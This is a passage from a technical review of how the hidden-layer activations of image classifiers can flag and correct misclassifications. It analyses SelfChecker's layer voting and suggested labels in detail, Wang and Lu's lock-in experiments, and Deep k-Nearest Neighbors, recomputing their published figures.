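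By this measure, the evidence for the right answer was present in 84.4% of errors for one model (LLaVA) and 70.0% for the other (Qwen). Veikherman and colleagues also calculated lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, which allow for mistakes by the classifier. To calculate them, they used images in which they had made the object harder to see. Suppose the classifier finds no evidence in 16% of errors normally, and in 70% once the object is obscured. If it also finds none at least 70% of the time when evidence is truly absent, then evidence is absent in at most 0.16/0.70, or 23%, of errors and present in at least 77%. The bound assumes that obscuring an object is a fair stand-in for missing evidence.

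A follow-up experiment tested whether the models could use this evidence. Increasing a model's attention to the object corrected errors with detected evidence at twice the rate of errors without it. This supports correction better than only reading the hidden layers does, because the intervention changed the model's own computation.

Even so, the classifier's task was much easier than a detector's. It received the right answer and the object's location, and only had to check whether the evidence supported that answer. A detector would have to run the same check on every candidate colour and choose among them, as some separately trained correctors do with a language model's answers. It also could not rely on one layer, since Veikherman and colleagues found no single layer where the evidence became readable for both models and all attributes.

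### Correcting before and after a decision locks in

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, directly changed the hidden layers of image classifiers and measured the effect on the output. They studied errors caused by misleading cues, mainly in two datasets. In Waterbirds, 95% of the training images of waterbirds show them over water, so a classifier learns to rely on the background and may label a land bird over water as a waterbird. In UrbanCars, the misleading cues are the backgrounds and the objects next to the cars.

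For each image, they made a second version with the cue removed, for example by replacing the water with land. They kept the pair if this lowered the raw score of the predicted class by at least 0.5. They then ran both versions through the classifier. At one layer, they replaced the original image's activations at the cue's location with those from the second version, then ran the remaining layers. They repeated this separately for every layer or block of layers.

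The effect at layer l is

withdrawability = (original score − score after replacement at l) / (original score − score without the cue).

Suppose the raw score for "waterbird" is 6 over water and 2 over land. If replacing the background's activations at an early layer lowers the score from 6 to 2.4, withdrawability is 3.6/4 = 0.9, so the replacement has removed most of the background's influence. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 5.5, withdrawability is about 0.13, because the water's influence has already spread to other parts of the layer. Wang and Lu say the decision has locked in at the first layer that begins a run of three with withdrawability at or below 0.2.

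Between 86% and 93% of the pairs showed a stable lock-in, depending on the network and dataset, and the median lock-in point was 57–66% of the way through the network. Replacing a wider area around the cue moved lock-in to a later layer but did not eliminate it.

In practice, nobody has a version of the image without the cue, so Wang and Lu trained a correction module to estimate the missing activations from the rest of the layer. They applied it at each layer in turn. Averaged over both datasets and two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the final label was correct 94.1% of the time when they applied the module one layer before lock-in, 91.8% at lock-in and 89.2% one layer after it.

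These percentages cover all the pairs with a lock-in point, including images that the classifier labelled correctly before any correction. The uncorrected classifier was right about 95% of the time on these datasets. The percentages therefore show that the same correction works better before lock-in, but they don't measure the share of errors it corrects.

The complete method, which also has to choose the layer, raised accuracy on the worst combination of class and cue from 75.8% to 93.8% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 77.3% on UrbanCars. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 96.8% to 96.3% on Waterbirds and from 94.7% to 94.6% on UrbanCars. The correction of attacked images by Roth and colleagues also greatly reduced one kind of error without a net gain.

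The results for choosing a layer are more encouraging. A small network, given only the image and the cue's location, chose a layer for each image or chose to make no correction. Its worst-combination accuracy averaged 85.6% over the two datasets, compared with 82.7% for the best single layer and 87.0% when Wang and Lu supplied the target layer from their measurements. The network therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain that the supplied layers gave over the best single layer.

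Lock-in limits how well the network's computation can be repaired from the cue's original location, but a detector could still read a label at an early layer and suggest it directly. This repair method also requires a mask that marks the misleading cue. The two datasets include these masks, but for an ordinary doubtful prediction, someone would first have to find out what misled the classifier.

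## How votes from hidden layers raise an alarm

SelfChecker gets a class from each hidden layer without training any internal classifiers. It compares the layer's activations for a new image with those of the training images in each class, and the closest class becomes that layer's vote. If too few layers vote for the classifier's prediction, SelfChecker raises an alarm. Xiao and colleagues choose the voting layers beforehand, using labelled validation data.

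### Comparing a new image with the training data

The set-up leaves the trained network unchanged. SelfChecker runs every training image through it, sorts the images by true class and records the activations at each layer. A 16-layer network with ten classes gives 160 collections of activation vectors, one for each class at each layer. Xiao and colleagues trained on 40,000 images from CIFAR-10, so each collection holds about 4,000 vectors. They used the same number of images from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, so each of those collections holds about 400.

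Many of these vectors are too long to use directly. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and produces a map of responses for each filter. With 64 filters and maps of 32 × 32 numbers, the layer produces 65,536 numbers per image. *Task-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using kernel density estimation* (2021) also reports that so many dimensions hinder density estimates on such maps. SelfChecker therefore replaces groups of numbers in each map with their average. Averaging over each whole map leaves 64 numbers, which show how strongly each filter responded but not where in the image.

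SelfChecker also drops neurons whose variance over the training images is below 10^-5 (a standard deviation of about 0.003), because nearly constant neurons add little information. The published pseudocode applies this cut-off within each class, which can discard useful neurons. For example, a neuron that stays at zero for every 6 but responds to many 1s would be dropped for class 6, even though it would help distinguish 6s from 1s.

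SelfChecker then estimates, for each layer and class, how densely the training vectors lie around any given point. Kernel density estimation does this by placing a bell-shaped curve, called a Gaussian kernel, over every training example and averaging the curves. For a single neuron, the density at x is

f(x) = (1 / (m·h)) × Σ K((x − x_i) / h), where K(u) = e^(−u²/2) / √(2π).

Here x_1 to x_m are the neuron's activations for the m training images of the class, and h is the bandwidth, the width of each curve.

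Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 1 and 3.2 for three training images of a "1", and 3.8, 4.0 and 4.2 for three training images of a "6". A new image gives an activation of 3. With a bandwidth of 1, the density is 0.15 for "1" and 0.24 for "6", which is higher because all three 6s are fairly close. With a bandwidth of 0.2, the densities are 0.40 for "1" and 0.0002 for "6", because the curves are so narrow that nearly all the density comes from the stray "1" at 3.2. The bandwidth needs to be large enough that one unusual training image doesn't determine the result, but small enough to preserve real differences between the classes.

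SelfChecker sets the bandwidth by Scott's rule, which in its common form multiplies the spread of the data by m^(−1/(d+4)), where m is the number of examples and d is the number of neurons. For 4,000 examples, this factor is 0.19 with one neuron and 0.89 with 64. The curves have to be wider with more neurons because the same number of examples then lie much further apart.

A layer's inferred class is the class with the highest density at that layer, however low that density is. If an image resembles nothing in the training data, the densities for all ten classes may be tiny, but the layer still votes for one of them.

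### Counting the votes

SelfChecker has a separate list of voting layers for each class the network can predict. For a given prediction, it looks up the list and computes

δ = (voting layers whose inferred class is the prediction) / (all voting layers).

In the example of the misread 6, the network predicted "1", and its three layers inferred 1, 6 and 6. If all three vote, only one agrees with the prediction, so δ is 1/3 and SelfChecker raises an initial alarm, which the suggestion step can still withdraw. The same network correctly classified an image of a 3. Its layers inferred 3, 3 and 2, so δ is 2/3 and SelfChecker raises no initial alarm.

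As with the confusion score, the layers don't have to vote for the same alternative, and votes of 1, 6 and 4 would also give a δ of 1/3. An alarm therefore requires less agreement among the hidden layers than a suggested label does.

Xiao and colleagues treat ties inconsistently. Their text calls a prediction doubtful when δ is below 0.5, but their pseudocode also raises the initial alarm when δ is exactly 0.5, which can happen when an even number of layers vote. Suppose two layers vote, and each independently disagrees with the classifier's output on 5% of correct predictions. The rule in the text flags only the 0.25% of correct predictions where both layers disagree with the output, while the pseudocode flags the 9.75% where at least one does. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many layers usually vote, so we can't tell how often ties decide the result.

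The researchers tested the idea behind the vote, which is that a prediction is more likely to be wrong when the layers' inferred classes differ from it. For every combination of network and dataset, they computed the rank correlation between the layers' agreement with the prediction and the prediction's correctness. The largest p-value was 3.09 × 10^-26, so chance doesn't explain the relationship. But each validation and test set has 10,000 images, enough for a correlation of only about 0.1 to produce such a p-value. The test shows that the votes carry some information about errors, but not that they separate right predictions from wrong ones well.

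### Choosing which layers vote

The misread 6 also shows how much the result depends on which layers vote. If only the first layer votes, δ is 1 and SelfChecker misses the error, but if only the second and third vote, δ is 0.

To choose the layers for the prediction "1", SelfChecker collects all validation images that the network labelled "1", rightly or wrongly. It tries every combination of layers on them, counts the justified alarms, false alarms and misses for each, and keeps the combination with the highest F1 score. It then repeats the search for every other class.

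A network with L layers has 2^L − 1 combinations, because each layer is either in or out and at least one must be in. That is 255 for the eight-layer network that Xiao and colleagues call ConvNet, 65,535 for VGG-16 and 1,048,575 for the 20-layer ResNet-20. The search is still practical at this size, because the inferred classes stay the same and only the votes need recounting. But every extra layer doubles the work. For 50 layers, a computer checking a million combinations per second would need about 36 years per class, so deeper networks would require a search that skips most combinations.

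The density estimates take a lot of time and memory even for a small network. To evaluate one CIFAR-10 image at one layer, SelfChecker compares it with the activations of all 40,000 training images. Eight layers and 10,000 validation images therefore require 3.2 billion comparisons. When Pinconschi and colleagues set up SelfChecker for ConvNet on CIFAR-10, it took 32 minutes and used up to about 43 gigabytes of memory. The comparisons probably account for most of that time, because 255 combinations of votes are quick to count.

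Trying so many combinations also risks overfitting, that is, choosing layers that happen to suit the validation images but work less well on new ones. The risk is greatest for very accurate networks, because they make few errors to learn from. ResNet-20 made 54 errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images. If it makes about as many on the validation images, each predicted class has five or six on average. The search then compares over a million combinations by how well they detect those few errors among roughly a thousand correct predictions, so many combinations must tie or differ by a single image. If a class has no validation errors, the F1 score is zero or undefined for every combination, and the search has no basis for choosing one.

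The combinations share most of their layers, so they behave much more alike than a million independent rules would, and the danger is smaller as a result. The best evidence that the search helps comes from VGG-16 on FMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Xiao and colleagues compared the selected layers with all 16 layers and with the same number of randomly chosen layers for each class. They switched off the step that can withdraw alarms, so these results are for the vote alone. The network made 625 errors on the 10,000 test images.

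| Voting layers | Justified alarms | False alarms | True positive rate | False positive rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 280 | 482 | 44.80% | 5.14% | 40.37% |
| All | 209 | 230 | 33.44% | 2.45% | 39.29% |
| Selected | 317 | 329 | 50.72% | 3.51% | 49.88% |

The selected layers detected 108 more errors than the full set but also raised 99 more false alarms. Using every layer probably misses errors because the layers near the output tend to share the network's mistakes and can outvote the rest. Randomly chosen layers had nearly the same F1 score as the full set, so the improvement comes from which layers vote rather than from using fewer. The comparison used test images that were not used in the search, so the selection did more than fit the validation data. But this network makes about 60 errors per class, ten times as many as ResNet-20 on MNIST, so overfitting should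 be a smaller problem here than it is for ResNet-20.

The only other published comparison is for Chauffeur, a network that predicts steering angles for a self-driving car. The F1 scores were nearly the same, at 6.80% with random layers, 7.03% with all layers and 7.21% with the selected ones. Xiao and colleagues write that their other networks behaved similarly but don't give the figures.

Even with the selected layers, slightly more than half of the alarms on FMNIST were false, so automatically replacing labels would lower accuracy however good the suggestions were. The layer search doesn't prevent this, because the F1 score weights misses and false alarms equally. With the complete detector, which can withdraw alarms, the same network had 293 justified alarms and 81 false ones.

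### Alarm rates on ordinary images

The table shows the complete detector's results on unaltered test images. The first ten rows come from the original experiments, and the last two from a 2022 extension. The final column is calculated from the accuracy and the two alarm rates.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share of alarms that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
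| MNIST | ConvNet | 99.36% | 62.50% | 0.23% | 63% |
| MNIST | VGG-16 | 98.87% | 74.34% | 0.31% | 73% |
| FMNIST | ConvNet | 92.13% | 41.55% | 0.51% | 87% |
| FMNIST | VGG-16 | 93.75% | 46.88% | 0.86% | 78% |
| FMNIST | ResNet-20 | 92.74% | 51.79% | 0.98% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.45% | 61.89% | 2.04% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 92.17% | 49.30% | 1.16% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 92.08% | 52.15% | 0.64% | 88% |
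| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 66.79% | 84.22% | 6.57% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20 | 69.52% | 80.97% | 7.09% | 83% |
| MNIST (2022) | ResNet-20 | 99.46% | 59.26% | 0.32% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 (2022) | ConvNet | 44.04% | 92.32% | 48.46% | 71% |

Xiao and colleagues report averages of 60.56% for true positives and 2.04% for false positives across the first ten rows, which combine two quite different groups. On the three datasets with ten classes, the alarm caught an average of 55% of errors and flagged 0.84% of correct predictions. On CIFAR-100, it caught 83% and flagged 6.8%. With a hundred classes, a layer can infer many more classes other than the predicted one, and has only about 400 training images per class for comparison. Both differences probably make the alarm more frequent, whether the prediction is right or wrong.

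*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks for Anomalies and Adversaries in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2022) reports averages of 63.10% and 5.77% for an extended system, SelfChecker++. The extended system suggests labels by a different method but raises alarms in the same way. The rates for the ten original combinations are identical, and the averages changed only because the paper adds the last two rows.

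ConvNet on CIFAR-100 accounts for nearly all of the increase in false alarms. The false positive rate averages 1.9% over the other eleven combinations. The network is wrong more often than right, and the detector flags about 7,300 of its 10,000 predictions, including nearly half of the correct ones. The F1 score is still 80.12% because most of the predictions are wrong. Even a detector that flagged every prediction would score 72%.

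Pinconschi and colleagues independently repeated one of the original experiments, ConvNet on CIFAR-10. They measured a true positive rate of 63.99% and a false positive rate of 2.97%, compared with 61.89% and 2.04% in the original paper. The F1 scores were almost the same, at 72.63% and 72.69%. This is good evidence that the published program works as described on that network, but nobody could check the other nine results in the same way because the published software package includes no other network.

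They also ran the program with only the network's dense layers, which come after the convolutional layers. Each neuron in a dense layer receives input from every neuron in the layer before. The rates were 63.63% and 2.57%, with a slightly higher F1 score of 73.05%. On this network, the early layers seem to add little to the alarm, even though the method was inspired by the discovery that they can hold the right label.

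### Steering angles and attacked images

Chauffeur and a second driving network, DAVE-2, output an angle instead of a class, so Xiao and colleagues adapted the vote. They called an output anomalous if its error exceeded a cut-off derived from the validation data. A layer voted "anomalous" if the density of its activations fell below another cut-off. SelfChecker detected 99.01% of the anomalies for DAVE-2 and 93.44% for Chauffeur, with false positive rates of 9.37% and 4.56%. Because anomalies were rare in both tests, only about a third of the alarms for DAVE-2 and about 23% for Chauffeur were correct.

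In their 2022 paper, Xiao and colleagues also tested the alarm on adversarial images from four attack methods, mixed with ordinary test images. They counted all wrong predictions as errors to detect. The true positive rate averaged 70.09%, ranging from 39.83% for one attack on MNIST to 84.59% for another on FMNIST.

False alarms were more frequent than in the earlier tests. The false positive rate for ConvNet on FMNIST was 7.3–7.7%, compared with 0.51% on ordinary images alone, and the paper doesn't explain the increase. All four attack methods target only the classifier, so the results don't cover attackers who also try to evade the detector.

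### What the alarm needs in order to work

SelfChecker assumes that new inputs resemble both the training data and the validation images, which determine which layers vote. If a hospital replaces its scanner, for example, the new scans may produce activations that match the wrong class, or match no class well, and the layers that worked on the old scans may work poorly on the new ones. In a preliminary test, Xiao and colleagues added slight random noise to the test images and found that SelfChecker performed about as well as before. They give no figures, and the test doesn't cover larger changes.

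SelfChecker also needs access to the activations, so someone who uses a classifier through an online service that returns only labels or scores can't apply it. It needs the training data at set-up too, and its density estimates store the activations of every training image for later comparisons.

Finally, the network needs enough layers for a vote to be informative. Xiao and colleagues expect the method to be weaker on shallow networks but don't test this. Pinconschi and colleagues tried it on 29 small networks with two to six layers, which classify rows of numbers such as bank customer records. The original program crashed on them during density estimation. When the estimate covers several neurons, it uses a covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together, and the calculation fails if one neuron's activations are an exact multiple of another's.

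After Pinconschi and colleagues modified the calculation to avoid the crash, SelfChecker's false positive rates ranged from 5% to 100%. These rates are hard to interpret because some of the underlying counts don't match. For one network, the paper lists 202 errors on the test data, but the counts used to score SelfChecker add up to 538. The crash is the more reliable finding, and it shows that the density estimates need adjustment before they work on data very different from images.

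## How the same votes produce a suggested label

To suggest a label, the detector needs votes that favour one particular alternative, not just votes that differ from the prediction. The simplest rule would be to take the most common vote. For the misread 6, the votes were 1, 6 and 6, so this rule gives "6". SelfChecker uses a more elaborate rule because networks make some mistakes far more often than others. As Xiao and colleagues point out, a network often labels a 1 as "7" but seldom as "2". A hidden layer that infers 1 is therefore better evidence of an error when the prediction is "7" than when it is "2".

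SelfChecker learns these patterns from the validation images. It finds the layers that best recognize each kind of mistake and gives more weight to common mistakes.

### Choosing layers for each kind of mistake

For the prediction "1", SelfChecker collects the validation images that the network labelled "1" and that raised an initial alarm, then sorts them by true label. Some are 1s, so their alarms were false, and the rest are 6s, 7s and other digits that the network misread. For each true label, SelfChecker tries every combination of layers and keeps the one that infers that label most accurately. It repeats this process for every other prediction. The layers that best recognize a misread 6 may differ from those that best recognize a misread 7, and both may differ from the layers that vote on the alarm.

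This search measures how often a combination of layers infers 6 for images that are truly 6s, but not how often it infers 6 for other images. A layer that inferred 6 for every image would score 100% on misread 6s, although its vote would carry no information. Real layers are less extreme, but the search still favours layers that infer a class too often.

It also splits the validation images into very small groups. With ten classes there are 90 possible kinds of mistake, and with a hundred there are 9,900. On the 10,000 test images of FMNIST, the voting layers of ResNet-20 raised 402 justified alarms before any withdrawals, an average of four to five for each kind of mistake. On CIFAR-100 they raised 2,571, about one for every four kinds. The validation sets are the same size as the test sets, so the search probably has about as many examples.

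When a group contains a single image, any layer that happens to infer the image's true class has 100% accuracy. The accuracy SelfChecker records for a rare mistake may therefore be much higher than the same layers' accuracy on new images.

### From votes to a score

Let A be the number of validation alarms for a prediction p. Let n_t be the number of those images whose true label is t, and acc_t the accuracy of the layers chosen for t on them. The number of false alarms is then n_p. The original prediction gets the weight

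w_p = n_p × acc_p / A

and every other class t gets the weight

w_t = n_t × acc_t / (A − n_p).

When a new image raises an initial alarm, SelfChecker calculates a score for each class:

score_t = (layers chosen for t that infer t / all layers chosen for t) × w_t.

The class with the highest score becomes the suggested label. If that class is the original prediction, SelfChecker withdraws the alarm.

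Suppose the detector raised 100 alarms on validation images that the classifier had labeled "1". Of these images, 40 were actually 1s, 45 were 6s and 15 were 7s. The chosen layers had accuracies of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. The table gives the weights and the scores for two new images.

| Class | Weight | Score for the misread 6 | Score for a second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.20 | 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.07 | 1/3 × 0.20 = 0.07 |
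| 6 | 45 × 0.8 / 60 = 0.60 | 1 × 0.60 = 0.60 | 0 × 0.60 = 0 |
| 7 | 15 × 0.6 / 60 = 0.15 | 0 × 0.15 = 0 | 1/3 × 0.15 = 0.05 |

The three layers infer 1, 6 and 6 for the misread 6. Suppose SelfChecker chose all three layers for class 1 and only the second and third for class 6. Then the vote share is one third for class 1 and one for class 6. The shares don't have to add up to one because they use different groups of layers. Class 6 has the much larger share, so SelfChecker confirms the alarm and suggests "6".

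For the second image, the layers infer 1, 7 and 4. Only one of the three matches the prediction, so SelfChecker raises an initial alarm. But neither alternative gets more votes than the other, and the class with the highest score is "1", so SelfChecker withdraws the alarm.

The two weight formulas have different denominators, so the weights exaggerate how likely the alternatives are. If both formulas divided by 100, the weights would be 0.20, 0.36 and 0.09. Dividing by 60 instead makes the weights for "6" and "7" two thirds larger. The exaggeration grows with the share of false alarms. If 90 of the 100 images had been 1s and only eight had been 6s, accuracies of 0.8 for both would give weights of 0.72 for "1" and 0.64 for "6", although there were eleven times as many 1s. Xiao and colleagues don't explain why they chose these formulas.

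A class that never occurred among the validation alarms for a prediction gets a weight of zero. In the example, a 4 that the network classifies as "1" may still raise an alarm, but SelfChecker can't suggest "4" even if every layer infers it. With 2,571 justified alarms on CIFAR-100, at least 7,329 of the 9,900 kinds of mistake would have a weight of zero. This must affect a smaller share of actual errors, because common mistakes are the most likely to appear in the validation set. The published pseudocode doesn't specify what to suggest when every class has a score of zero.

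### Using the scores to correct the alarm

Xiao and colleagues call this second check on the alarm "boosting". It can add alarms as well as withdraw them. SelfChecker uses another set of layers and weights for predictions that the voting layers accepted, and raises an alarm if a class other than the predicted one scores highest.

The second set seems to use the same formulas, with accepted predictions in place of alarms. Suppose the voting layers accepted 1,000 validation images as "1", of which 980 were 1s, 15 were 6s and five were 7s. With accuracies of 0.98 for "1" and 0.8 for "6", the weights are 980 × 0.98 / 1,000 = 0.96 and 15 × 0.8 / 20 = 0.60. If half the layers chosen for "1" infer "1" and all the layers chosen for "6" infer "6", the scores are 0.48 and 0.60. SelfChecker then raises an alarm and suggests "6", even though only 1.5% of the accepted validation images were 6s.

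In practice, withdrawals have the larger effect. Xiao and colleagues measured the alarms of ResNet-20 with and without boosting on two datasets. The 2021 paper and its 2022 extension report the same results.

| Dataset | Boosting | Justified alarms | False alarms | True positive rate | False positive rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | Off | 402 | 323 | 55.37% | 3.48% | 55.41% |
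| FMNIST | On | 376 | 91 | 51.79% | 0.98% | 63.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | Off | 2,571 | 930 | 84.35% | 13.38% | 78.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | On | 2,468 | 493 | 80.97% | 7.09% | 82.14% |

On FMNIST, boosting reduced false alarms by 232 and justified alarms by 26, a ratio of about nine to one. On CIFAR-100, it reduced them by 437 and 103, or about four to one. These are net changes, and Xiao and colleagues don't say how many alarms boosting added and how many it removed. With VGG-16 on FMNIST, boosting reduced false alarms by 248 and justified ones by 24, so the result isn't limited to ResNet-20.

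Boosting also makes automatic replacement much more realistic. Without it, the suggestions for ResNet-20 on FMNIST would have to be right after 80% of justified alarms to avoid lowering accuracy, since there are 323 false alarms for 402 justified ones. With boosting, they would have to be right after 24%. On CIFAR-100, boosting lowers the required percentage from 36% to 20%.

### Accuracy with and without the suggestions

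Xiao and colleagues compared each network's accuracy with and without applying SelfChecker's advice. For the eight networks with ten classes, the advice raised accuracy by 0.138 percentage points on average. The largest gain was 0.34 points, for VGG-16 on MNIST. For the two networks with a hundred classes, accuracy fell by about 0.65 points on average. They report no results for the driving networks because the test data label situations only as normal or anomalous, which isn't enough to suggest a steering direction.

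The paper doesn't report how often the suggested labels are right, but if every alarm leads to a replacement, the net gain in accuracy and the alarm counts determine this. Every test set has 10,000 images, so 0.01 percentage points of accuracy is one image. For ConvNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 18 images even though 164 false alarms replaced correct labels. The suggestions must therefore have been right for 182 of the 1,210 justified alarms, or 15%.

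In the table below, only the accuracies come directly from the paper. The other columns are arithmetic from the accuracies and alarm rates.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy without → with suggestions | Justified alarms | False alarms | Correct suggestions | Hit rate | Break-even hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvNet | 99.36% → 99.37% | 40 | 23 | 24 | 60% | 58% |
| MNIST, VGG-16 | 98.87% → 99.21% | 84 | 31 | 65 | 77% | 37% |
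| FMNIST, ConvNet | 92.13% → 92.34% | 327 | 47 | 68 | 21% | 14% |
| FMNIST, VGG-16 | 93.75% → 93.78% | 293 | 81 | 84 | 29% | 28% |
| FMNIST, ResNet-20 | 92.74% → 92.80% | 376 | 91 | 97 | 26% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.45% → 80.63% | 1,210 | 164 | 182 | 15% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.17% → 92.41% | 386 | 107 | 131 | 34% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 92.08% → 92.11% | 413 | 59 | 62 | 15% | 14% |
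| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 66.79% → 66.16% | 2,797 | 439 | 376 | 13% | 16% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 69.52% → 68.85% | 2,468 | 493 | 426 | 17% | 20% |

The alarm counts reproduce the published F1 scores, so rounding has little effect. A more serious uncertainty is how Xiao and colleagues scored the suggested labels. They say they count a suggestion as correct only if most of the selected layers infer the true label, but the scoring rule can also produce a label that only a minority of those layers infer. If they counted such suggestions as wrong even when they matched the true label, the real hit rates would be higher than those in the table.

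Most of the hit rates look low. Across the eight networks with ten classes, 713 of the 3,129 suggestions made after justified alarms (23%) were right. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks had a hit rate of 15%, only slightly better than the 11% expected from random picks.

The suggestions were much better on MNIST, probably because digits are simple enough for the hidden layers to infer the right class more often. But there were few mistakes left to correct, so ConvNet's suggestions increased the number of correct labels by only one, despite having the second-highest hit rate in the table.

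Most of the gains are also small enough to be chance. For VGG-16 on FMNIST, the suggestions corrected 84 labels and spoiled 81. If corrections and spoiled labels were equally likely, the difference would typically vary by about the square root of their total, here about 13 images. VGG-16's gain of 34 images on MNIST is clearly more than chance, with a typical variation of only about ten. ConvNet's gain of 21 on FMNIST is about twice the typical variation, and its gain of 18 on CIFAR-10 is about equal to it. The losses on CIFAR-100 are slightly more than twice the typical variation. Xiao and colleagues averaged results over three runs, which may reduce the noise, but they don't report how much the runs differed.

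They argue that even a gain of 0.2 points, or 20 fewer mistakes in 10,000 decisions, matters for a self-driving car, which makes tens of decisions per second. But this is a net gain, because replacing labels also introduces new mistakes. On CIFAR-10, ConvNet's suggestions corrected 182 wrong labels but made 164 correct ones wrong. In a car, this would be an improvement only if the new mistakes were no more dangerous than the old ones.

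### The missing comparison with simpler suggestions

Xiao and colleagues compare their suggestions only with the unmodified network, so the experiment doesn't show whether hidden layers are a better source of suggestions than the second-ranked label.

For many of these networks, the second-ranked label could beat SelfChecker's suggestion without being right very often. Suppose it replaced that suggestion on the same alarms for ConvNet on CIFAR-10. If it were right for 20% of the 1,210 flagged errors, it would correct 242 labels, for a net gain of 78 instead of 18. If it were right for half of them, the net gain would be 441, or 4.4 percentage points. The published figures don't include top-2 accuracies, so we don't know how often it would be right. Theory and the results on other datasets suggest the rate could well be above 15%, but the errors that raise an alarm may be harder to correct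 than the rest.

There is also no comparison with a plain majority vote, or with the same layers without weights, so the value of the second search is unknown. The boosting results show that the scores identify false alarms well. That is easier than suggesting a label, because it only requires comparing the prediction with all the alternatives together, not choosing among them.

When Pinconschi and colleagues reran SelfChecker on ConvNet and CIFAR-10, they reported how well it raised alarms but not how often its suggested labels were right. They also couldn't change the program to print its verdict for each image, because the code that makes the decisions is tightly coupled to the code that scores them.

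Their alarm counts show how easily the original gain could disappear. They measured 1,251 justified alarms and 239 false ones, which raises the break-even hit rate from 14% to 19%. If the suggestions were still right for 15% of the justified alarms, they would correct 188 labels and spoil 239. The original gain of 18 images would become a loss of 51, even though the F1 scores of the two experiments are almost identical.

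### Why a hundred classes go worse

Xiao and colleagues give two explanations for the losses on CIFAR-100. Finding the right class among a hundred is harder than finding it among ten, and CIFAR-100 has only 100 validation images per class, compared with 1,000 for CIFAR-10. In their experience, the advice improves accuracy when there are more than 200 images per class. They don't show the experiments behind this threshold, and none of the datasets in the paper has between 100 and 1,000 validation images per class.

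The derived hit rates support these explanations for VGG-16, whose suggestions were right 34% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 13% on CIFAR-100. ResNet-20's hit rate, however, was slightly higher on CIFAR-100, at 17% compared with 15% on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell because false alarms rose relative to justified ones, which raised the break-even hit rate from 14% to 20%. More validation data might reduce this ratio of false to justified alarms too, since the same images determine which layers vote and when SelfChecker withdraws an alarm.

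The hit rate of 13–17% on CIFAR-100 is far above the 1% that random picks among the other 99 classes would achieve, so the hidden layers do contain information about the right label. But the suggestions are not accurate enough to make up for the false alarms.

A minimum number of alarms for each common mistake might be a better requirement for the validation data than a minimum number of images per class, but Xiao and colleagues didn't test this. An accurate network can have a thousand images per class and still make each kind of mistake only once or not at all. On the MNIST test set, ConvNet had 40 justified alarms for 90 possible kinds of mistake.

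### Suggestions for attacked images

In 2022, Xiao and colleagues also tested the suggestions on the mixtures of ordinary and adversarial images that they used to test the alarm. These mixtures combine three datasets with four attack methods. SelfChecker's suggestions raised the networks' average accuracy from 48.68% to 51.20%, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.02 percentage points to a gain of 6.45 percentage points.

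These gains are much larger than on ordinary images because there are so many errors to correct and so few false alarms, not because the suggestions are better. On CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD, which changes an image in many small steps, the network got 5,227 of every 10,000 images in the mixture wrong. SelfChecker raised about 4,000 justified alarms and 170 false ones, which replaced correct labels with wrong ones. Accuracy still rose by 0.65 points, or 65 images, so about 235 of the 4,000 suggestions were right. That is a hit rate of 6%, and the break-even rate was only 4%.

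Across all 12 combinations of dataset and attack, the same calculation gives hit rates between 6% and 22%, averaging 12%. In eight of the 12, the suggestions were right less often than a random pick among the other nine classes. The alarm worked much better on the same mixtures, so hidden layers can show that an attacked image is unusual without showing what it depicts.

Xiao and colleagues write that SelfChecker's improvement over the original model "is not significant". They explain that an attack disturbs the layer outputs, which makes voting an unstable way to choose a label. Their extended system, SelfChecker++, no longer uses the votes to suggest a label.

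## Taking the suggestion from similar training examples

SelfChecker reduces each layer's comparison with the training data to a single vote. A detector can instead look up the individual training examples most similar to the new input and take the suggested label from them. If the examples nearest to the misread 6 are mostly 6s, the detector suggests "6" and can show those examples to the person who reviews the alarm.

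### Counting neighbours at every layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) leaves the trained network unchanged and replaces only the last step, which picks the label. The method runs the training examples through the network and stores every layer's activations. For a new input, it finds the k training examples with the most similar activations at each layer and collects their labels. The paper uses k = 75, so a four-layer network gives 300 labels.

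For each class j, they then count the neighbours that disagree with it:

α(x, j) = number of neighbours of x, over all layers, whose label is not j.

To find out what count is normal, they calculate the same number for several hundred held-out examples, using the true label of each. The p-value of class j is

p_j = share of held-out examples with a count of at least α(x, j).

The method outputs the class with the largest p-value. The "credibility" of this label is its p-value, and the "confidence" is 1 minus the second-largest p-value.

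Suppose k is 5 and the misread 6 passes through three layers, which gives 15 neighbours. Nine are 6s, five are 1s and one is a 4. The number of neighbours with a different label is therefore 6 for "6", 10 for "1", 14 for "4" and 15 for every other digit. If 12 of 100 held-out digits have a count of at least 6, three have at least 10 and none has 14 or more, the p-values are 12% for "6", 3% for "1" and 0% for the rest. The method outputs "6" with a credibility of 12% and a confidence of 97%.

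The confidence is high because no other digit has much support. The credibility is low because "6" has less support than most held-out digits have for their true labels. A credibility of 12% doesn't mean that "6" has a 12% chance of being right. Papernot and McDaniel found high confidence for a large majority of inputs, so they mainly use credibility to judge a prediction.

Apart from ties, the output is the most common label among all the neighbours, because a class with fewer disagreeing neighbours can't have a smaller p-value. The held-out data only affect how credible that label looks. Every layer has equal weight, whereas SelfChecker uses validation data to choose layers. But SelfChecker counts each layer as a full vote however narrow the margin, while here a layer with 40 neighbours labelled "6" and 35 labelled "1" contributes almost equally to both classes.

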